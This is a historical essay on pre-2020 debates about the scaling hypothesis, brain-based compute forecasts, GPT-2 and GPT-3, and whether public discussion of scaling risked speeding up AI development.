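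The critic gave good examples. DeepMind's Atari program had no memory, so DeepMind was working on a network with a separate memory store. Geoffrey Hinton wanted to build three-dimensional geometry into networks for vision. The critic considered Watson, a question-answering program, the best language system yet made. Watson used neural networks only as components, and the critic expected a single network with the same computing power to do worse.

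Cannell's defence was fairly modest. He said that a network with a memory store was still a neural network, and dismissed Watson because it was not an AGI. But he agreed that designs still had a lot of room for improvement, and denied that deep learning "as it exists today" was the grail of AI. So even the most committed advocate on the site was defending something closer to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis, and did not claim that bigger versions of the networks of 2015 would be enough.

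The critic described the practice of 2015 accurately but wrongly expected vision and language to need ever more specialised networks. OpenAI built both GPT-2 and GPT-3 on one general design, the Transformer.

V_V objected instead that deep learning needed far too much data. Good image recognition took an enormous collection of labelled photographs, mediocre translation took a million pairs of sentences, and an Atari game took days of continuous play. People learn from much less, which suggested that they start with more built-in knowledge. Cannell answered that people come to an Atari game with years of practice at seeing and moving, while the program was beating them by its third day of experience. GPT-3 did not remove V_V's objection, since it too needed far more language than a person does, but it showed that inefficient learning need not stop a laboratory that has the text and can pay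 for the computing.

One reader accepted Cannell's approach but questioned his arithmetic. Cannell had estimated 10 billion synapses per graphics processor, so the reader calculated that a brain with 150 trillion synapses would need 15,000 processors, and asked why Cannell had suggested 1,000. Trial and error might then multiply the total by ten or a hundred. This question was more useful than the one about whether foals can walk for estimating when AGI would arrive.

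Cannell also challenged the critic to make specific five-year predictions about deep learning, and said he expected to win any bets. The critic replied with more arguments but no predictions. The five years ended just after GPT-3 appeared, so even a short list of predictions would now be good evidence of what an informed sceptic expected.

### Dettmers and the complexity of neurons

In July 2015, Dettmers argued on his blog that forecasters had badly underestimated the brain's computing power. He objected to counting only synapses and firing rates, because recent findings showed that dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, produce their own electrical spikes. In his model, a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, the type then used to recognise images. From this he estimated that the whole brain performs about 10²¹ operations a second, which he called a lower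 bound because it left out most of the chemistry inside the cell.

His figure is ten million times Moravec's and 100,000 times the high synapse count in the table above. Over 10⁹ seconds it comes to 10³⁰ operations, or about three million times GPT-3's training run. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on a benchmark designed to resemble practical work, so its successors would have to double that speed about 21 times:

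log₂(10²¹ / (0.58 × 10¹⁵)) ≈ 21

Dettmers dated this to 2037 under Moore's law, 2053 at the average pace of the past sixty years, and 2078 if each doubling took three years. He favoured 2078 or later, perhaps beyond 2100. Machines training one network together must constantly exchange parameters, and the speed of the links between them was doubling only about every three years. Past some point, adding computers would slow training. This was a serious practical objection to scaling, and it did not depend on his model of the neuron.

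He thought it naive to hope that better algorithms would need much less computing than the brain, which evolution had optimised for hundreds of millions of years. He also complained that nobody could disprove this hope. He saw some truth in the reply, typical of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that aeroplanes fly on simpler principles than birds, but thought the main question was how much of the brain's detail one could leave out. By his own account that might be a great deal, since he wrote that the cerebellum does almost all the brain's computing while the cerebrum performs almost all the important functions.

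Dettmers thought the similarity between neurons and convolutional networks was a strong reason to believe that deep learning was on the right path, although he was certain that it would not be enough in its existing form. He disagreed with Cannell mainly about how much computing AGI would take. GPT-3 was not AGI, so its results could not prove him wrong. But OpenAI did manage to spread GPT-3's training over a large cluster, and the model was useful for many tasks after less than a millionth of the computing he attributed to thirty years of a human brain.

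### The later dispute about what Yudkowsky believed

After language models became famous, people on the forums argued about who had been wrong. Branwen wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. He thought Yudkowsky had mainly objected that they were black boxes, too hard to make safe, and had been wrong about timing. Branwen said he had made the same mistake, along with nearly every LessWrong reader who looked at networks then. He remembered them as astonishingly unimpressive in 2008, when even a keen promoter could claim little more than winning a contest in reading handwritten digits.

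Another commenter had a different memory of how visible the promise of neural networks was. They cited a 2007 lecture, apparently by Hinton, about a network that learned mainly from unlabelled handwriting, and said it had felt like the first big leap in decades. Both accounts were written long afterwards.

Yudkowsky's critics read his old posts as dismissing neural networks. One critic collected passages and asked, for each, whether someone who expected networks to succeed would have written it. In one passage, Yudkowsky mocked neural networks as everyone's stock idea for a brilliant new AI, even though networks were thirty years old and still had not produced general intelligence. His defenders replied that he was attacking a bad argument for networks and had not predicted that they would fail.

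The post of 17 November supports the defenders on the narrow point. Yudkowsky wrote that rule-based AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon, and he said nothing comparable about networks. His statement also rules out another critic's claim that he was still backing symbolic AI in about 2015. That critic also remembered a Facebook comment from around then in which Yudkowsky doubted that deep learning was the royal road to AGI. He may well have written it, but the critic's memory is weak evidence without the text of the comment.

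Branwen's version is still too generous. Opacity can't have been Yudkowsky's main objection, because his post called networks easier to analyse than their rivals. He also gave no date for their success, so nothing in the post shows that he expected them to work eventually and was wrong only about the timing. He ridiculed the enthusiasts and said he was no fan of neurons, as one would expect from someone who doubted that networks would lead to AGI but hadn't ruled it out.

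### How cool the reception was

Cannell's post was fairly popular. One reader called it one of the best they had seen on LessWrong. Two others thought it belonged in Main, the site's more prominent section, and one of them said the upvotes made this clear. Several of his critics also praised the post or moved some way towards his view.

Low vote and comment counts are harder to interpret. In October 2012, a month after AlexNet's victory, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, invited readers to discuss Yudkowsky's post again. The invitation has four votes and no comments. Readers may have agreed with Yudkowsky, been bored, or missed one item in a long series of reposts, so the lack of comments doesn't show that they were hiding their views on neural networks.

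Most of the written objections were reasoned disagreements about the brain, the need for hand-designed networks, or the amount of computing required, but some came from distrust. When Cannell claimed that the brain was close to the physical limits of efficiency, the critic in the second thread would not change their mind because they did not know the physics and could not tell experts from crackpots. That is a reasonable policy for a non-expert. Cannell did not help his case by telling the critic to update, provide evidence or stop wasting his time, and another reader rebuked him for rudeness.

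None of these objectors argued that Cannell should have kept quiet. They thought he was wrong or couldn't tell whether he was right. Readers who agreed with him but were afraid to spread the idea would have had no reason to comment, so the threads can't show how many there were.

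## Public arguments about deep learning and scale, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, people who argued in public that AGI might be near began to base their arguments less on the brain and more on what deep learning had already achieved. They now included the head of a large grant-maker and researchers at OpenAI. Most of them argued that methods much like the existing ones might lead to AGI and that this was reason enough to prepare, which was a weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis.

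### Two arguments for preparing

In May 2016, when Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority, its head set out part of the reasoning on its website in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support the 10 per cent, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent.

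An important question was how many separate algorithms intelligence needs. Many people Karnofsky spoke to assumed that reading papers, choosing research questions and designing experiments would each require a different algorithm. Others suspected that the brain uses a few algorithms repeatedly. Karnofsky considered the question open but thought recent progress had provided more evidence for the second view. In the best-known image-recognition contest, the lowest error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, compared with 5.1 per cent for a trained human. Deep learning was largely responsible for the improvement, and researchers were applying it to more and more tasks.

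Karnofsky relied most on three young machine learning researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they had drafted a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI could not. The list was not obviously long, and Karnofsky reported that further work on deep learning might solve many of the problems. Together, the group's views suggested a chance of 10 per cent or more. They worried that unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabelled data, might prove hard enough to slow progress dramatically. GPT-2 and GPT-3 later learned from unlabelled text.

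None of this amounts to the scaling hypothesis. Karnofsky allowed for one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning, and he gave hardware trends little weight. He thought affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power, but that this was little help in predicting when AI would match the brain's abilities.

Karnofsky wrote that his view rested on many undocumented conversations, and the group had not decided whether to publish its list. Readers learned the probability and the advisers' names but little of the technical argument, so they had to take much of his case on trust. Amodei later made a stronger case for scale in a memo that he did not publish. Karnofsky's claim was bold for its time. Toner, an AI policy writer who once sat on OpenAI's board, later remarked that Karnofsky had used 8,500 words to justify the claim that the chance of advanced AI by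 2036 was greater than 10 per cent.

Paul Christiano came closer to the scaling hypothesis in a blog post of 19 November 2016. He introduced the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new discoveries about how intelligence works. He pointed out that researchers could already write a learning program that might become superhuman if they ran it with enough computing power and adjusted its settings for long enough, but that nobody could write even a speculative program for making such a system safe.

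Christiano thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that people would build prosaic AGI. His main evidence was that, over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that required an understanding of how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level systems within 10 to 20 years. He expected them to learn mainly from rewards, as game-playing programs did, and did not mention predicting text.

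He was asking readers to plan for this possibility, even if they thought scaling was very unlikely to lead to AGI. He guessed that an hour of safety work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AGI came later. Someone who accepted that figure and gave early AGI a 10 per cent chance should care slightly more about the early case than the late one, since 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1. Early AGI was also more likely to be prosaic, because there would be less time for new ideas.

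### OpenAI's figures on compute

Neither Karnofsky nor Christiano said how quickly researchers were increasing the compute they used. Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and his colleague Danny Hernandez answered that in May 2018, in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They estimated the compute behind well-known results, either by counting the operations in the network or by multiplying the number of processors by their speed, the days of training and the fraction of the processors' capacity that the program actually used. For AlexNet, the second method gives:

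2 processors × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, roughly 300,000 times more than AlexNet about five years earlier. At the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, the increase would have been about tenfold. The day after OpenAI published its estimate of how quickly training compute was doubling, the research group AI Impacts recorded the figure as 3.5 months in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). OpenAI's page now gives 3.4 months.

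Faster chips explained some of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop.

Amodei and Hernandez were cautious about what the trend meant for AI. They wrote that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably "within many current domains", and they treated data and better algorithms as separate causes of progress. They concluded that policymakers and researchers should prepare for systems far beyond existing ones, but they did not predict AGI. They also listed important results that had needed little compute, including the original Transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. In 2020, OpenAI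 used about 41,000 times as much to train GPT-3, which is also a Transformer. The example supports the weak form of the scaling hypothesis, since someone had to invent the architecture before anyone could scale it up.

### How long the trend could last

In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018), Carey estimated when the largest AI experiments would become unaffordable if their compute kept growing tenfold a year. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that the price of a given amount of compute would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, which a company like Google or Amazon might spend on one experiment, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would reach $200 billion in 5 to 6 years. The American government might spend that much, which was 1 per cent of national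 income, the share it spent at the height of the Manhattan Project. A small error in Carey's formula makes costs rise too slowly, and correcting it brings the government's limit forward by less than half a year. Specialised chips that were a thousand times cheaper to use could extend the trend by another 3 or 4 years.

So the trend had at most about ten years left, but Carey also found that it might pass some interesting levels of compute before it ended. He asked how much compute it would take to simulate a human brain through 18 years of childhood, a brain playing Go for 300 years (about as long as AlphaGo Zero's games would have taken at an hour each), and the whole evolution of nervous systems.

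| Level of compute | Petaflop/s-days | When the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood, using Moravec's low estimate of the brain | 200 | Already passed by 2018 |
| Childhood, using the median estimate | 7 million | Within 3.5 years |
| 300 years of Go, using the median estimate | about 100 million | About 14 months later |
| Childhood, simulating the brain's chemistry | 7 × 10¹³ | Not before the money runs out |
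| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10²¹ or more | Many decades away |

The brain estimates differ so much that the table can support almost any forecast. Someone who believed Moravec's figure had to explain why AGI did not already exist, and the obvious answer was that nobody had the right algorithm. Carey acknowledged that the forecasts depended on algorithms, and for the childhood comparison he assumed that the AI would learn as efficiently as a person and have similar data and built-in knowledge. He guessed that AGI would need less compute than a rerun of evolution, but could not say whether it would come before or after the Go level. He also suggested a simpler test, under which anyone who thought AGI was further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect AGI to take more than six years.

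In December, Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, disputed the usual interpretation of OpenAI's figures as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used them to argue that near-term AGI was plausible. Garfinkel thought they could easily support the opposite conclusion. If compute had grown 300,000-fold, each tenfold increase had produced less progress than people had supposed. He also argued that the growth could not last, so progress should slow when it stopped.

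The right reading depends on what one thinks AGI requires. If AGI needs roughly as much compute as a brain, then what matters is whether the trend reaches that amount, and it matters little how much progress the earlier increases produced. If one judges the distance to AGI by what AI systems can do, Garfinkel's point is strong, because the field had made its gains by increasing its spending and could not keep making them at the same rate that way.

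The trend slowed much sooner than Carey's limits required. Had it continued from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest training run would have grown roughly 500-fold. But GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, as Branwen noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. OpenAI used that compute to train on text instead of Go, so the total compute of the largest experiment was a poor guide to how capable and general the resulting system would be.

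### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* on 13 March 2019. Sutton (2019) claimed that seventy years of AI research had shown general methods that use computation to be the most effective, "and by a large margin". He argued that researchers kept forgetting this because the available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer time, he wrote, computing becomes far cheaper, and general methods overtake those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

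Suppose expert knowledge makes a chess program as strong as a general program with ten times the computing power. If the price of computing power falls tenfold every four years, the expert program's advantage lasts about four years. Researchers are tempted to make the mistake of relying on expert knowledge because four years is long enough to publish several papers.

Sutton compared kinds of method and did not say that the general methods of 2019 were good enough. His lesson would still hold if AGI needed a general learning algorithm that nobody had found. He also gave no date for AGI. His essay is therefore good evidence against building human knowledge into programs but rather weak evidence for the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. Later writers often treated these two claims as the same.

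The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that Sutton had counted only one kind of human ingenuity, that every success so far had needed a great deal of ingenuity somewhere, and that a solution should be judged by everything it requires, including energy. This is a fair correction. The networks that won image-recognition contests, for instance, relied on a human-designed assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks's point weakens the claim that compute alone produced these successes, but it does not show that future systems will need as much ingenuity as past ones.

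The LessWrong user lahwran posted a link to Sutton's essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. One commenter went well beyond Sutton's claims, saying they thought a Transformer alone could do the kind of abstract planning that MIRI researchers considered dangerous, if its training required it to become a general agent. Another called the essay perhaps the most important lesson of the 2010s, obvious to outsiders but resisted by biased insiders. The second comment was written for the site's retrospective review of 2019 posts, after GPT-3 appeared, so it doesn't show how LessWrong received the essay when it was new.

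### Two readings of GPT-2

GPT-2 came out a month before Sutton's essay and gave people on the forums a concrete example to argue about. On 19 February 2019, Scott Alexander published *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence* on Slate Star Codex. He was impressed that the model had learned skills such as counting to five (with mistakes) and making acronyms because they helped it predict text, even though nobody had set out to teach them.

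Critics called GPT-2 a mere pattern-matcher that recombined text from the internet. Alexander answered that people do much the same. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a more careful one changes some words, and a still more careful one changes the structure. The most careful keeps only the idea and can express it in any words, and we no longer call that plagiarism. If understanding is at the far end of that range, a program might reach it by getting better at what GPT-2 already did.

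He also expected GPT-2 to fail if someone asked it in words for the sum of 4,008 and 2,006. But he could imagine a similar program with a thousand times more training data and computing power learning how sentences about sums work, and so becoming able to do simple arithmetic. OpenAI tested something close to this fifteen months later. GPT-3, with 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, got most three-digit sums right, although it was less reliable with longer numbers.

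This was an unusually clear public prediction that a bigger text predictor would gain a specific new ability. Alexander had tens of thousands of readers, so the idea was hardly a secret in 2019. But he did not claim that a scaled-up GPT-2 would be an AGI, and he gave no date, so he too is only a partial forerunner.

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who wrote often about AI, published *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* six days later. GPT-2's samples read like normal prose when she skimmed them, and she noticed the contradictions only when she read carefully. She concluded that OpenAI had built a program that could pass for human with readers who were not concentrating. She connected this with Robin Hanson's earlier observation that many students answer essay questions by combining phrases that usually occur together, with little understanding.

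Both writers thought that GPT-2 resembled something people do. Alexander took the resemblance as a sign that more of the same might lead to understanding. Constantin's version leaves open the possibility that concentrating is a different process, which no amount of skimming adds up to. GPT-3's arithmetic is some evidence against this, since people can't usually add three-digit numbers without concentrating. It doesn't settle the question, because a person who concentrates gets nearly all such sums right and can go on to longer ones.

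### GPT-3: a disappointment or a breakthrough

OpenAI released its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. Almost at once, the blogger nostalgebraist posted *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* on LessWrong. He called GPT-3 just a bigger version of GPT-2. He thought that GPT-2 had been the real advance because it had shown researchers how powerful large Transformers were, and that by 2020 they all knew this already.

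His other complaint was that OpenAI had mostly tested GPT-3 by showing it a few examples of a task in its input and asking it to continue. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which researchers adjust a model's parameters on examples of the task. A year later, in *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) pointed out that on most of the tests GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller. So either GPT-3 was much more capable than its scores suggested, or making the model 500 times larger had added hardly any intelligence, and OpenAI's results could not show which. He compared this to finding a superintelligent alien and reporting only that it scored about 100 on an IQ test while blind drunk and playing eight games of chess.

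He was therefore calling the paper disappointing, not the model, though the title makes this easy to miss. In November 2021 he softened the complaint, adding that a study from that March had found a better way to adapt GPT models to a task, which made them competitive with BERT models of similar size.

Branwen's essay reached almost the opposite conclusion. GPT-3 had an old and simple design, and OpenAI had trained it in the simplest way, yet its loss was still falling along the predicted line. He argued that a program trained only to predict text must eventually learn to reason, and he described how its loss would fall as it learned. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning words lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People score roughly 0.7. Near that level, the program has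 already learned the easy patterns, and reducing the loss further depends on knowing things such as whether a character in a story is still alive.

These last improvements may bring important abilities even though they lower the loss only slightly. Branwen estimated that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference.

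nostalgebraist accepted most of this. In his 2021 post he agreed that the loss would continue to fall with more compute and data, that it might fall all the way to the true randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of all human abilities. He doubted that models would become smarter fast enough to matter. If the abilities that make up general intelligence lie in the last sliver of loss, reaching them might take vastly more compute than anyone could buy. In his view, larger models mostly made existing strengths more reliable. Branwen's pronoun example can support either side, since it shows both that small improvements matter and that they may be very hard to reach.

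Branwen answered the question of speed by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2. He put GPT-2's loss at 3.32 and GPT-3's at 1.73, concluded that it had halved, and asked what another fall of 30 per cent might bring. But he had mixed up his units. The first figure is in bits, while the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the same units, the losses per token are:

GPT-2: ln 10 ≈ 2.30

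GPT-3: 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 1.73

A model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute: 2.57 × 3,640,000^−0.048 ≈ 1.24

The fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was thus about 25 per cent, and a thousandfold increase in compute would bring another 28 per cent. The comparison is rough because OpenAI trained the two models on different text. Still, the correction strengthens Branwen's argument, because the next step would be slightly larger than the one that had impressed him, not smaller as he had thought. It does not resolve nostalgebraist's question of whether GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2.

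Branwen also thought that few organisations would act on the result. In his view, OpenAI had bet on scale while DeepMind and Google, which had more money and hardware, were too cautious to do so. Five months after GPT-3, he noted that nobody had trained another model close to its size. He later wrote, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), that the consensus in May 2020 had been that the GPT-3 paper was a disappointment. He was an interested party, and one critical post on LessWrong does not establish a consensus. But the slow response from other laboratories suggests that many researchers did not see GPT-3 as a reason to change their plans.

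### What Branwen believed before GPT-3

Branwen wrote in his own essay that he had been "highly skeptical" of the scaling hypothesis's advocates when he first took an interest in AI, between 2004 and 2010, because their case seemed to him like numerology. People often remember him as having believed in scaling for years. The argument about predicting text had never convinced him either. GPT-3 surprised him because he had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, and thought the large language models after GPT-2 showed that the curves were starting to bend, which might make it hard to justify going further.

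He wrote that the hypothesis had looked more plausible every year since 2010, which suggests that he was growing more sympathetic to it. But he wrote this after GPT-3 and has kept revising the essay. One passage is dated October 2020 and an editorial note is dated October 2025, so the current wording is not a reliable record of what he thought in May 2020, let alone in 2018. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write poetry before GPT-3 came out, which shows that he was following language models closely, but this is not a claim that scaling them would produce AGI.

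By his own account, GPT-3 did much to persuade him, and he afterwards became the hypothesis's best-known public advocate. He named Moravec, Legg, Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and the Swiss-based researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as the "diehard connectionists" who could have foreseen the 2010s, and did not include himself. He also wrote that he knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of the size at which the new abilities would appear.

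## Why some insiders thought that discussing scaling would speed up AI

Some people who took scaling seriously thought that a convincing public argument for it could do harm, even if nobody misused the idea. A post might persuade someone with influence over a budget, such as a researcher or a funder, that larger networks lead to AGI. A laboratory would then invest in scaling sooner, AGI would arrive earlier, and people working on safety would have less time.

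Any of these steps can fail. The reader may already agree, or may be unable to persuade an employer. The laboratory may have been about to make the bet anyway. If the scaling hypothesis is false, a laboratory that believes it will waste money and may even reach AGI later. So people who feared discussion had to think that the idea was probably right and that those who could act on it had not yet accepted it.

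Nick Bostrom had named the general worry in a 2011 paper on information hazards, meaning risks that come from spreading true information. He distinguished several kinds. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard, because the details are dangerous. The thought that splitting atoms could make a bomb is an idea hazard, because it is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an already public idea to people who had overlooked it.

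The scaling hypothesis was mostly an attention hazard. Moravec and Cannell had published their arguments, and any AI researcher could find them, but a new post could make a reader take seriously an idea that most of the field considered simplistic. The equations of Kaplan and colleagues were closer to a data hazard, since a laboratory could use them to work out how large a model to build with a given budget.

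### Reduced openness at MIRI and OpenAI

In November 2018, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced a policy of making most of its new research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares feared that some results would help others improve capabilities, and that MIRI could not reliably tell in advance which ones. He also worried that researchers might stop having useful thoughts if they had to ask whether each one was safe to publish.

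The policy is good evidence, from before GPT-3, that a leading safety organisation thought publication could speed up AI. It is not evidence that MIRI was hiding an argument for scaling, because it covered MIRI's own work, which had little to do with large language models. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that projects became secret around 2017, before the policy was announced. MIRI later changed course, writing in its 2024 communications strategy that it needed to reach the general public as well as policymakers, because elected politicians want to please their constituents.

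Almost from the start, OpenAI's founders expected to become less open. In December 2015, days after they announced the company, Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that giving everyone access to powerful AI could be disastrous. Someone sent the essay to Elon Musk, and on 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever replied to its argument in an email to Musk and two other founders. He granted that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in March 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

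OpenAI made a milder version of the point publicly in its April 2018 charter. It was then publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It also feared a late race to AGI in which nobody would have time for adequate precautions, which is the last step in the argument for silence.

Neither document mentions scaling, and Sutskever worried more about who would get the technology than about when. The email is more interesting as evidence of who read the blogs, since it shows that a Slate Star Codex essay had reached the people running a major laboratory in sixteen days. That essay urged caution, but one in favour of scaling could presumably have reached them just as quickly.

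### The comparison with nuclear weapons

LessWrong's clearest defence of reticence before GPT-3 was a 2019 reply to Taylor's post *The AI Timelines Scam*. Taylor had complained that people in AI safety wanted to discuss strategy privately so that others would not get the wrong ideas, and that they justified this with frightening stories and little evidence. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that it had once been sensible to keep quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible, because scientists might have had private information on the question, including hunches from their own experiments. Similarly, someone might expect AGI soon because two existing technologies would fit together neatly, and announcing this would make it more likely that somebody combined them.

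The employee admitted that someone who told nobody about the combination might never learn that others had already tried it and found that it didn't work. The employee therefore thought private discussion was much better than none, but doubted that public discussion would catch many more such mistakes.

The comparison has some historical support. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to withhold measurements of how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, because that number determined whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway, and within weeks physicists in Germany and Britain had alerted their governments. But Szilard wanted to protect a measurement that few people could make, and a forum writer who argued for scaling from brain size or the success of AlexNet had no such measurement to withhold. The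 comparison fits researchers inside laboratories much better, because they had unpublished results.

Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. The MIRI employee used the Space Shuttle to make a related point about strategy. The American government's claim that the Shuttle would save money was implausible, so the Soviets assumed that it had a secret use and built a copy. If it had had one, they might have found it by asking themselves what the Americans knew.

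Another commenter proposed a compromise in which a forecaster could publish a full probability distribution for the arrival of AGI, say what share of it came from technical views that would stay private, and explain the rest. The commenter argued that this would have little downside and would avoid some of the damage that secrecy did to safety research. Researchers whose beliefs go unexamined are more likely to be wrong and to work on the wrong problems. Secrecy also makes them waste time reconstructing each other's arguments and deciding whom to trust, makes coordination harder, and leads outsiders to take the field less seriously. The commenter added that predictions of the path to AGI are usually wrong, which makes publishing them less dangerous. The MIRI employee mostly agreed.

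Taylor thought it absurd to call a topic dangerous and refuse to give even an abstract argument for keeping it secret. She thought people could use historical examples, or show the sensitive material to a third person whom both sides trusted. A reader with no connection to MIRI objected that demanding an argument would punish honest researchers. If they knew something dangerous, they would have to reveal it or lose their reputation, and they might avoid research that could put them in this position.

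Taylor's suggestions seem reasonable for the scaling hypothesis. An outsider could understand why a persuasive essay about larger networks might be dangerous without learning how to build one. But it was harder to explain the danger without naming the idea, and naming the idea causes most of the harm in an attention hazard.

### What LessWrong users said in 2021

In her 2021 post, Taylor recalled that people had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about timing would bring it sooner. A reader asked whether anyone actually believed this. The reader thought forum talk was very unlikely to affect the date, while safety researchers could gain a lot from thinking more clearly about when AI would arrive.

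One commenter "kind of" believed that discussing scaling had sped up AI. They thought that discussion of short timelines had influenced research on scaling laws, which had influenced OpenAI's decision to scale aggressively, and that this had sped up progress "by a decent amount". They said the discussion itself had a small effect and guessed that its benefits were larger. But the forum was very close to some of the world's best AI laboratories, and over the years the commenter had come to think that more important people in AI read it than they had once supposed. They said they would not consider someone crazy for concluding that the discussion had done more harm than good.

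This is the most direct claim that forum discussion affected scaling, but the commenter named no post, reader or decision, and was recalling the history more than a year after GPT-3. Without further evidence, the claim is an informed opinion.

Another participant distinguished between saying that AGI will come soon and explaining how someone will build it. Stating a date on LessWrong seemed harmless to this participant. An explanation could be harmful if it described an obscure line of research, or if it offered new evidence or a good new argument for a well-known line that most people still rejected, such as the scaling hypothesis. Still, the participant found it hard to imagine that a company leader who had ignored GPT-2, GPT-3 and everything Branwen and OpenAI had written would change course because of one more LessWrong post, as opposed to an article by a famous researcher or politician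 in a major newspaper.

By this standard, a bare forecast like the one Taylor remembered wanting to publish should have caused no trouble. But the same participant pointed out that someone who believes AGI is near because of a particular technique may keep the date private too, because readers will ask for the reasons. This helps explain how reluctance to discuss methods could also make people reluctant to discuss timelines.

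A third commenter gave a harmless example of an idea that might have been worth hiding. Around 2014, they thought researchers could treat a song as a picture of its frequencies and apply existing image software to it. The first similar paper they knew of came out in 2018. Posting the idea in 2014 might have brought the paper forward by years, or it might have done nothing, because the idea may have been bad and music companies had little reason to fund such work.

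Someone else thought this kind of danger was rare, because few people know a path to AGI precisely enough to reveal it. They also thought that if a path is simple enough for an outsider to see, others will soon find it anyway. The scaling hypothesis is a difficult case for this argument because an outsider could state it in a sentence, but many well-funded experts had heard it and did not believe it.

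The person questioning the first commenter suggested that by 2021 it was too late to keep the scaling hypothesis quiet. The commenter disagreed, because most AI companies still did not take the hypothesis seriously and more of them could start competing. A reader agreed that more competitors could enter.

### Money and conviction

Branwen explained in 2020 why companies might ignore an idea that was open to everyone. He wrote that research of this kind depends on resources multiplied by fanaticism. He got the direction of his inequality wrong, as a reader pointed out, but his meaning was clear:

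resources × conviction > threshold

Suppose a company's resources multiplied by its conviction must reach a threshold of 100. A company with resources of 200 needs a conviction of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a company with 1,000 needs only 0.1. Branwen's main example was AlexNet. Many companies could have afforded to train large image-recognition networks years earlier, but nobody did until the computing cost only about $1,000 and a few believers could pay for it themselves.

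In this model, an essay can increase conviction but cannot provide money, so it is most dangerous when a rich sceptic reads it. If the company with 1,000 units has a conviction of 0.05, a small change of mind is enough. Branwen thought that Google and DeepMind were in roughly this position because they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

One reader wondered whether it was good for Branwen's comment to get much attention, since it was in effect a persuasive essay about why other groups should compete with OpenAI, which the reader thought cared more about the public good than most. Another answered that technology executives would hardly need an essay to make them ask why a competitor had an ability they lacked, and that OpenAI had given them far better evidence by selling access to GPT-3. A third replied that executives can ask that question for years without acting on it, and gave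 the example of carmakers, who had known for at least fifteen years that electric cars were the future but had been slow to build them.

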